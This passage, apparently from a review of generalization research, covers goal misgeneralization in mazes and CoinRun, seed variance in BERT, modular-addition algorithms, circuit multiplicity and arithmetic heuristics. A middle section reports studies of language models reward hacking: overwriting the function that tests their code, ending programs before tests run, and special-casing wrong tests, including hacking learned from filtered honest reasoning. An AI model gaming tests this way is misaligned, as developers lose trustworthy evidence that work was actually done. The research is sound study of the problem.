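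Agents sometimes keep using a shortcut even when it occasionally fails during training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to find it anywhere, according to a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The amount of variation needed evidently depends on the task.

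### Mazes that separate search from rules of thumb

Another project used mazes to study how a network finds its goal. It trained small transformers by imitation, without any reward. Each training text listed a maze's connections in random order, followed by the start, the target and the shortest path, and the network learned to predict the next position on the path. This task is similar to the graph search tasks described earlier.

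Before reporting results, the project's members wrote that the networks might memorise mazes, rely on heuristics (rules of thumb, such as remembered solutions to patterns that recur across mazes), or search by considering future steps before choosing the next one. They expected any search to be mixed with heuristics, and thought it fairly plausible that the networks would not learn to search systematically.

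Which of these a test can tell apart depends on the program that generates the mazes. Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, describe several such programs. Three of the options differ in a way that matters here:

| Mazes | Property | What they can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Forkless | Each position has at most two connections | Searching and following a corridor, once the first step is right |
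| Depth-first | Many forks but no loops, so only one route to the target | Finding the shortest route and finding any route without backtracking |
| Depth-first with extra openings | Loops, so there may be several routes | Much less, since a valid route may be too long |

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) compared a network trained on forkless mazes with one trained on mazes with forks. The table shows the results on new depth-first mazes of 6 by 6 positions.

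| | Trained without forks | Trained with forks |
|---|---|---|
| Path exactly correct | 24.2% | 82.4% |
| Path never crosses a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% |
| Path ends at the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |

The first network nearly always ended at the target, but it often got there by going through walls. Someone who checked only the last position would have judged the two networks about equally good. The researchers could use probes to reconstruct the maze from the second network's activity at a single point in the text, but they found no clear map of this kind in the first network.

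Forks in the training data may not be what taught the second network to represent the maze, because the two networks also differed in size and amount of training, and the first got only 38.3% of paths exactly right even on forkless mazes. The second network's share of correct paths fell to 29.3% on depth-first mazes of 7 by 7 positions, which were larger than the densely connected mazes it had trained on, so it wasn't a general maze solver.

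The probes also couldn't show that the network used its map. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two better networks, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the maze network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Some components represented a connection between two particular positions. When the researchers switched one on, the maze network often acted as though that connection existed. Switching a component off to remove a connection worked less well.

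This is good evidence that the networks used a map, but either a search or a heuristic could use one. The networks had also trained only on mazes without loops, where several procedures give the same answer.

One such procedure is dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks off any position with only one open neighbour, except the start and the target. In a maze without loops, only the correct path remains. If there are loops, they remain too, and the answer is wrong. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested for dead-end filling in networks that receive the maze as an image and apply the same layers repeatedly. One network, trained only on small mazes without loops, gave the same output as dead-end filling, mistakes included, on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes.

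A further test contradicts the apparent finding that the network uses dead-end filling. All the training mazes had started at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues moved the start elsewhere, the network's accuracy on small mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have worked.

The researchers then trained new networks on mazes in which each of the 16 inner walls had a 1% chance of being open, so about 15% of the mazes contained a loop. Accuracy across the test mazes rose sharply. As in CoinRun, making the shortcut, here dead-end filling, fail occasionally had a large effect. But the new networks coped less well with larger mazes, and the researchers couldn't match their behaviour to any known algorithm.

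### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

Developers often train language models to program by rewarding code that passes tests. A model is reward hacking when it earns that reward without solving the problem. In *Steering RL Training*, the language model Qwen3-4B could either solve programming problems or overwrite the function that tested its code. It learned to overwrite the function in every run, usually within 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards did so 79% of the time.

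Developers can make hacking impossible by closing the loopholes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a study that does this as a control. The study's main environment has 103 problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by copying in the expected answers. A second version closes every loophole, which helps separate the effects of learning to hack from the effects of training on the problems.

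If the loophole remains, developers can penalise the hacks they detect, or screen them out so that the model trains only on legitimate solutions. Screening resembles filtering a corpus, and one might expect it to work if the detector makes no mistakes.

A 2025 experiment, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, shows how it can fail. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Passing that test required a special case, such as code that returns 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The experiment had four steps:

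1. Instruct the model to pass the tests even if this takes special cases, and warn it that it won't be rewarded otherwise. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. Generate ten answers per problem, select honest ones and discard any remaining hacks. An AI judge did most of the checking, and the researchers removed two or three hacks that it had missed.
3. Delete the instruction from the prompts, but keep the model's reasoning and its honest code.
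4. Train the model on the resulting 146 examples.

(Training directly on selected answers is simpler than full reinforcement learning, but it also makes the approved behaviour more likely.)

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original did on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts.

They attribute the increase to the reasoning that came before the code. Half of the training examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered adding a special case before writing a correct solution. This reasoning responded to the user's request when the instruction was present, but training without the instruction taught the model to think about passing wrong tests unprompted, and it sometimes acted on those thoughts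 on new problems.

A dataset may therefore still teach a shortcut after every example of the shortcut's result is removed. As with the filtered language corpora, discarding the hacks removed only the direct evidence, and the reasoning in the honest examples could serve as indirect evidence.

### Objections and later experiments

Subliminal learning is a possible alternative explanation. In subliminal learning, a model's outputs carry traces of its tendencies that people can't see and that mainly affect copies of the same model. To test for this, the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already hacked often. Every model, though, hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it. Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, although it may have added to the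 effect in GPT-4o mini.

The results for the GPT-4.1 models also limit the claim, because training only on honest code may matter more than training on suspicious reasoning when a model already hacks a lot.

Readers of the experiment objected that the filter might have removed the problems that invite hacking, leaving those where a model talks about hacking and then doesn't do it. Choosing from ten answers reduces this risk, because many such problems will still have produced at least one honest answer. Readers also objected that the judge might have missed some hacks. The researchers had searched the examples by hand, and had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

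A more serious gap is the lack of a model trained on the code alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose in such a model, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. If it didn't, this would show only that the written reasoning matters, not that training had strengthened the internal computation behind it.

Training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. This comparison is also less striking than it sounds, because the models trained on hacks still had the instruction in their prompts and so could learn to hack only when told to. Training on hacks with the instruction removed produced the most hacking of all.

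The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack. It requires an unusual mismatch between the prompt that produced an answer and the prompt used in training.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a 2026 follow-up, reversed the mismatch by generating answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training the model as though the prompts had permitted it. This kept models from learning to write special cases for wrong tests, overwrite the functions that evaluate their code, or flatter users. The result supports the idea that a model learns from how an answer relates to its prompt, as well as from whether the answer is honest.

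Models can also learn a hack from text about it. *Research Note on Negated Reward Hacking* trained models on documents describing a hack before reinforcement learning began. Some of the documents presented the hack in negated form, but the models still learned about it. Both kinds of document led to more hacking later than in models trained on neither, which didn't hack at all. Each condition had only two runs, and the models without documents spent most of their training learning the answer format, so they may have had little chance to discover the hack.

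An agent can learn a shortcut from rewards only if it sometimes tries the shortcut. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that in many variations of reinforcement learning, models learned available, rewarded hacks very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. So if a model doesn't hack after its developers have closed a loophole or added a penalty, the change may not be the reason. To check, they also need to train the same model with the loophole open and unpenalised and see whether it learns to hack.

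## Same data, different algorithms

Most of the experiments so far changed the training data and looked for a change in the network. Networks trained on the same data can also differ, because training involves chance. A random number called the seed determines a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training examples. If different seeds lead to different rules, the data don't fully determine what a network learns.

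### One hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI. The runs all began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On ordinary MultiNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

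The researchers then tested the models on HANS, the challenge set about repeated words. In these three kinds of example, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and guessing would give 50%:

| Example | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
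| "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The scores in the first row have a standard deviation of 17 points, so the difference between two randomly chosen runs has a standard deviation of about 24 points, even though the training data is the same. Someone comparing two training sets with one run each could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the data.

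McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a training run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later evidence for this from Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that did well on the repeated-word examples and those that failed lay in separate basins (regions of weights with low loss).

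### Word order or sentence structure

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested how the training data affect this variation by training small transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, a network had to change "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by following a rule about word order and moving the first auxiliary verb, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary. The second rule is the correct one and depends on the sentence's structure. Both rules worked for every question in training.

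The test used statements like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the word-order rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A network scores 0% on this test if it follows the word-order rule and 100% if it follows the structural rule.

The training data also contained statements that the network only had to copy, and these affected which rule it used for questions. None of the 50 runs, each with a different random seed, learned the structural rule when the copied statements never had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above, but most runs learned it when every copied statement had one. The copied statements are indirect evidence about the rule for questions, much like the sentences that remained in the filtered language corpora.

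With a mixture of both kinds, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs settled on one rule and ended at 0% or 100%. Others kept moving back and forth between the two rules, so the rule they appeared to follow depended on when training stopped. Their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect throughout. An average of 50% over such runs might not describe any individual network.

More varied data made the outcome more predictable. When the copied statements had clauses in the middle but fewer than five sentence structures, the networks applied the structural rule only to structures they had seen. Between about 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, training reliably produced the structural rule.

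Removing a shortcut doesn't remove the effect of chance either, as Gray's mixed results on the XOR rule showed. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) describes a similar result for networks that generate strings of bits obeying parity rules. Near the limit of what they could learn, only one of three runs of one architecture learned the rule. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that networks trained on addition split into two groups, one much better than the other at adding longer numbers.

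### Two ways to add on a clock

In all these cases, a suitable test could reveal the difference between the runs, but not when two algorithms give the right answer to every question. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Clock and the Pizza* using modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 59 hours, so there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add.

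The networks often arranged the 59 numbers around a circle, as networks with fixed symbols tend to do. Each number $n$ had the position

$$E_n = (\cos wn, \sin wn), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59},$$

where $k$ is a whole number that determines the order of the numbers around the circle.

The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock adds the two angles. It uses identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

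so the network has to multiply, which it can do with attention. The score for each possible answer $c$ is then $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The other algorithm, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between the two numbers:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the line. This requires no multiplication of the inputs, only absolute values, which ordinary layers can compute easily. The score for answer $c$ is

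$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is a weakness because it can make different sums indistinguishable. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both midpoints lie at the centre even though the sums are 8 and 10. On a 59-hour clock, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks reduced this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$. One network got only 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it one circle, but 91.4% with three.

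The extra factor also helps distinguish the algorithms, because it makes the scores depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$. In a network that could not adjust its attention, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores when the researchers isolated one circle at a time, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the scores depended much less on the distance. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a point that depended on their width. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, which means that many must have used something else.

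In a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each group of neurons in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and a few groups together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

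Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They examined the signals reaching the neurons after the attention step in the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, these signals formed the flat disc expected of a Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks, with and without adjustable attention, were also very similar to each other.

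This is good evidence that the two kinds of network have more in common than you would expect from their names. But their scores depended on distance to different degrees, so part of the disagreement is about how large a difference must be to count as a different algorithm.

### Many circuits in one network

Looking inside a network may not settle which algorithm it uses. Researchers often try to find a circuit, the parts of a network and the connections between them that carry out one computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual methods lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

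The researchers ran each circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

A circuit that works alone may be a spare that the full network doesn't rely on. Méloux and colleagues therefore also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the intact network for neurons that represented the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

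When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be fine if the aim is only to predict or control a network. But the evidence for an attribution claim is weak if an incompatible claim passes the same tests.

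*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results for larger networks. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same symbols earlier. Circuits extracted using common symbols looked quite different from those extracted using rare ones. However, the connections found only with rare symbols also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

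Even repeated searches with the same kind of symbol produced different circuits. The search method removes connections that seem unnecessary, and when two connections can do the same job, small chance differences decide which one it keeps. Different circuits can therefore be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. This doesn't fully explain the findings of Méloux and colleagues, who found different algorithms that fit the same network, as well as different sets of connections.

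Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternatives were common for low-confidence answers but less common for high-confidence ones. It is still unclear how far the problem extends to large models.

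### A sieve instead of Euclid's algorithm

A network's mistakes can reveal a lot about its algorithm without a search for circuits. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the largest number that divides both of two numbers up to a million. The standard method, Euclid's algorithm, divides the larger number by the smaller one, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the division is exact. For 160 and 120, the first remainder is 40, which divides 120 exactly, so the answer is 40.

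A network given numbers in base 10 found the correct greatest common divisor for 84.7% of random pairs. But it could find only 13 of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100, all of them products of 2s and 5s. It answered 5 when the correct answer was 15, and 1 when the correct answer was 7. Its score was high because 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1.

Euclid's algorithm would not make these mistakes. Charton concludes that the network used a kind of sieve. It had learned a list of divisors and answered with the largest one that divided both numbers. In base 10, the last two digits are enough to check divisibility by numbers such as 4, 5 and 25. With longer training and larger bases, the network also learned small primes that don't divide the base. In base 1000, the network made no visible progress for 100 epochs, and then its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor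 is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs.

These rules describe the answers very accurately. Charton didn't examine the weights, though, so how the network tests for divisibility by 3 remains unclear.

Charton also varied the training pairs while always testing on numbers drawn uniformly. The middle columns are for base 10:

| Training pairs | Accuracy on random pairs | Divisors learned, out of 100 | Divisors learned in base 1000 |
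|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random numbers | 84.7% | 13 | 22 |
| More small numbers | 97.6% | 48 | 71 |
| More small numbers and more large common divisors | 94.3% | 65 | 91 |
| Uniform numbers, all common divisors equally frequent | Between 4% and 81% | Up to 17 | 95 |

In the last row, where all answers are equally frequent, base 10 accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single epoch, and then to 4%. A designer might expect this dataset to be the cleanest, because it removes the shortcut of always answering 1.

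The network still grouped pairs by divisibility as before. It put all pairs whose numbers shared neither 2 nor 5 as a factor into one group, whose correct answers include 1, 3, 7 and 9. In ordinary training data, 1 is by far the most common answer in that group, so it is the best guess. When the answers are equally frequent, no guess is better than the others. Over five successive epochs, the network's most common answer for the whole group was 1, then 19, 73, 7 and 13.

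Balancing thus changed the task from finding the greatest common divisor of two ordinary numbers to choosing among 100 equally likely answers. In base 1000, the network eventually learned 95 of the 100 divisors, more than with any other training data in the table. But it was right for only 43% of pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1, and 74% of those where it is 2. Since such pairs are common, these figures imply that it would get at most about 60% of random pairs right. Whether balancing helped depends on which of the two tasks the experimenter wanted the network to learn.

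### Arithmetic in language models trained on web text

Networks trained only on arithmetic may also differ from language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four pretrained models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, without training them further. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" immediately.

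To find the circuit, the researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, the circuit accounted for 96% of the full model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

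Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. When the answer is 158, many neurons each raise its score slightly, and no single neuron determines it. The researchers classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

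The contrast with modular addition may be smaller than it seems. Suppose one neuron responds to answers from 150 to 180 and another to even answers. Each is a crude heuristic, but together they leave only 16 candidates, and a few more conditions would identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues call a similar narrowing process an algorithm. The classification was also fairly lenient, since a neuron counted as a heuristic if the problems that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with the expected ones.

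The difference in training still matters. A network trained only on addition modulo 59 gets most of the possible questions many times and can use all its weights to answer them. A language model's training data has sums scattered through web text, where many partial rules may improve its predictions a little. The small networks show that transformers can learn to add with circles, but not that Llama does. Llama's heuristics also don't rule out that a model of its size could learn a single algorithm from other data. The four models date from 2021 to 2024, so the result doesn't establish how current models calculate.

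### Checks that narrow the alternatives

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how rare an outcome the researchers want to detect. If a share $q$ of runs learns a different rule, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a rule appears in one run in ten, there is a 73% chance that it won't appear in any of three runs, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Charton mostly reports the best of three runs. This is reasonable for a claim about capacity, because one success is enough, but it is weak evidence of what a typical run learns.

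Several successful runs may work in different ways. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes comparing circuits across seeds first by what they do, and then by other properties, such as when they emerge in training. Two circuits that match in several respects are more likely to be the same mechanism.

Researchers also need several out-of-distribution tests, because passing one doesn't rule out every shortcut. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models did very badly on the passive examples, so someone who tested the best model only on sentences like the one about the doctor and the lawyer could have greatly overestimated how much grammar it had learned.

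When two algorithms give the same answer on every input, researchers' remaining option is to intervene on the network, and the result can depend on how they do it. They can set a neuron's activity to zero or replace it with its activity on another input. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, these two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so a conclusion is safer if it holds under both.

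Testing the method on networks where the answer is known also helps, as Saparov and colleagues did when they looked for path-merging in an untrained network. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, either copying from the prompt or giving a memorised answer, depending on a cue. They first confirmed, by disabling components, that six of the networks used different parts for the two rules. Their circuit comparison then detected the difference in those six networks, which makes its failure to find one in the language models more informative.
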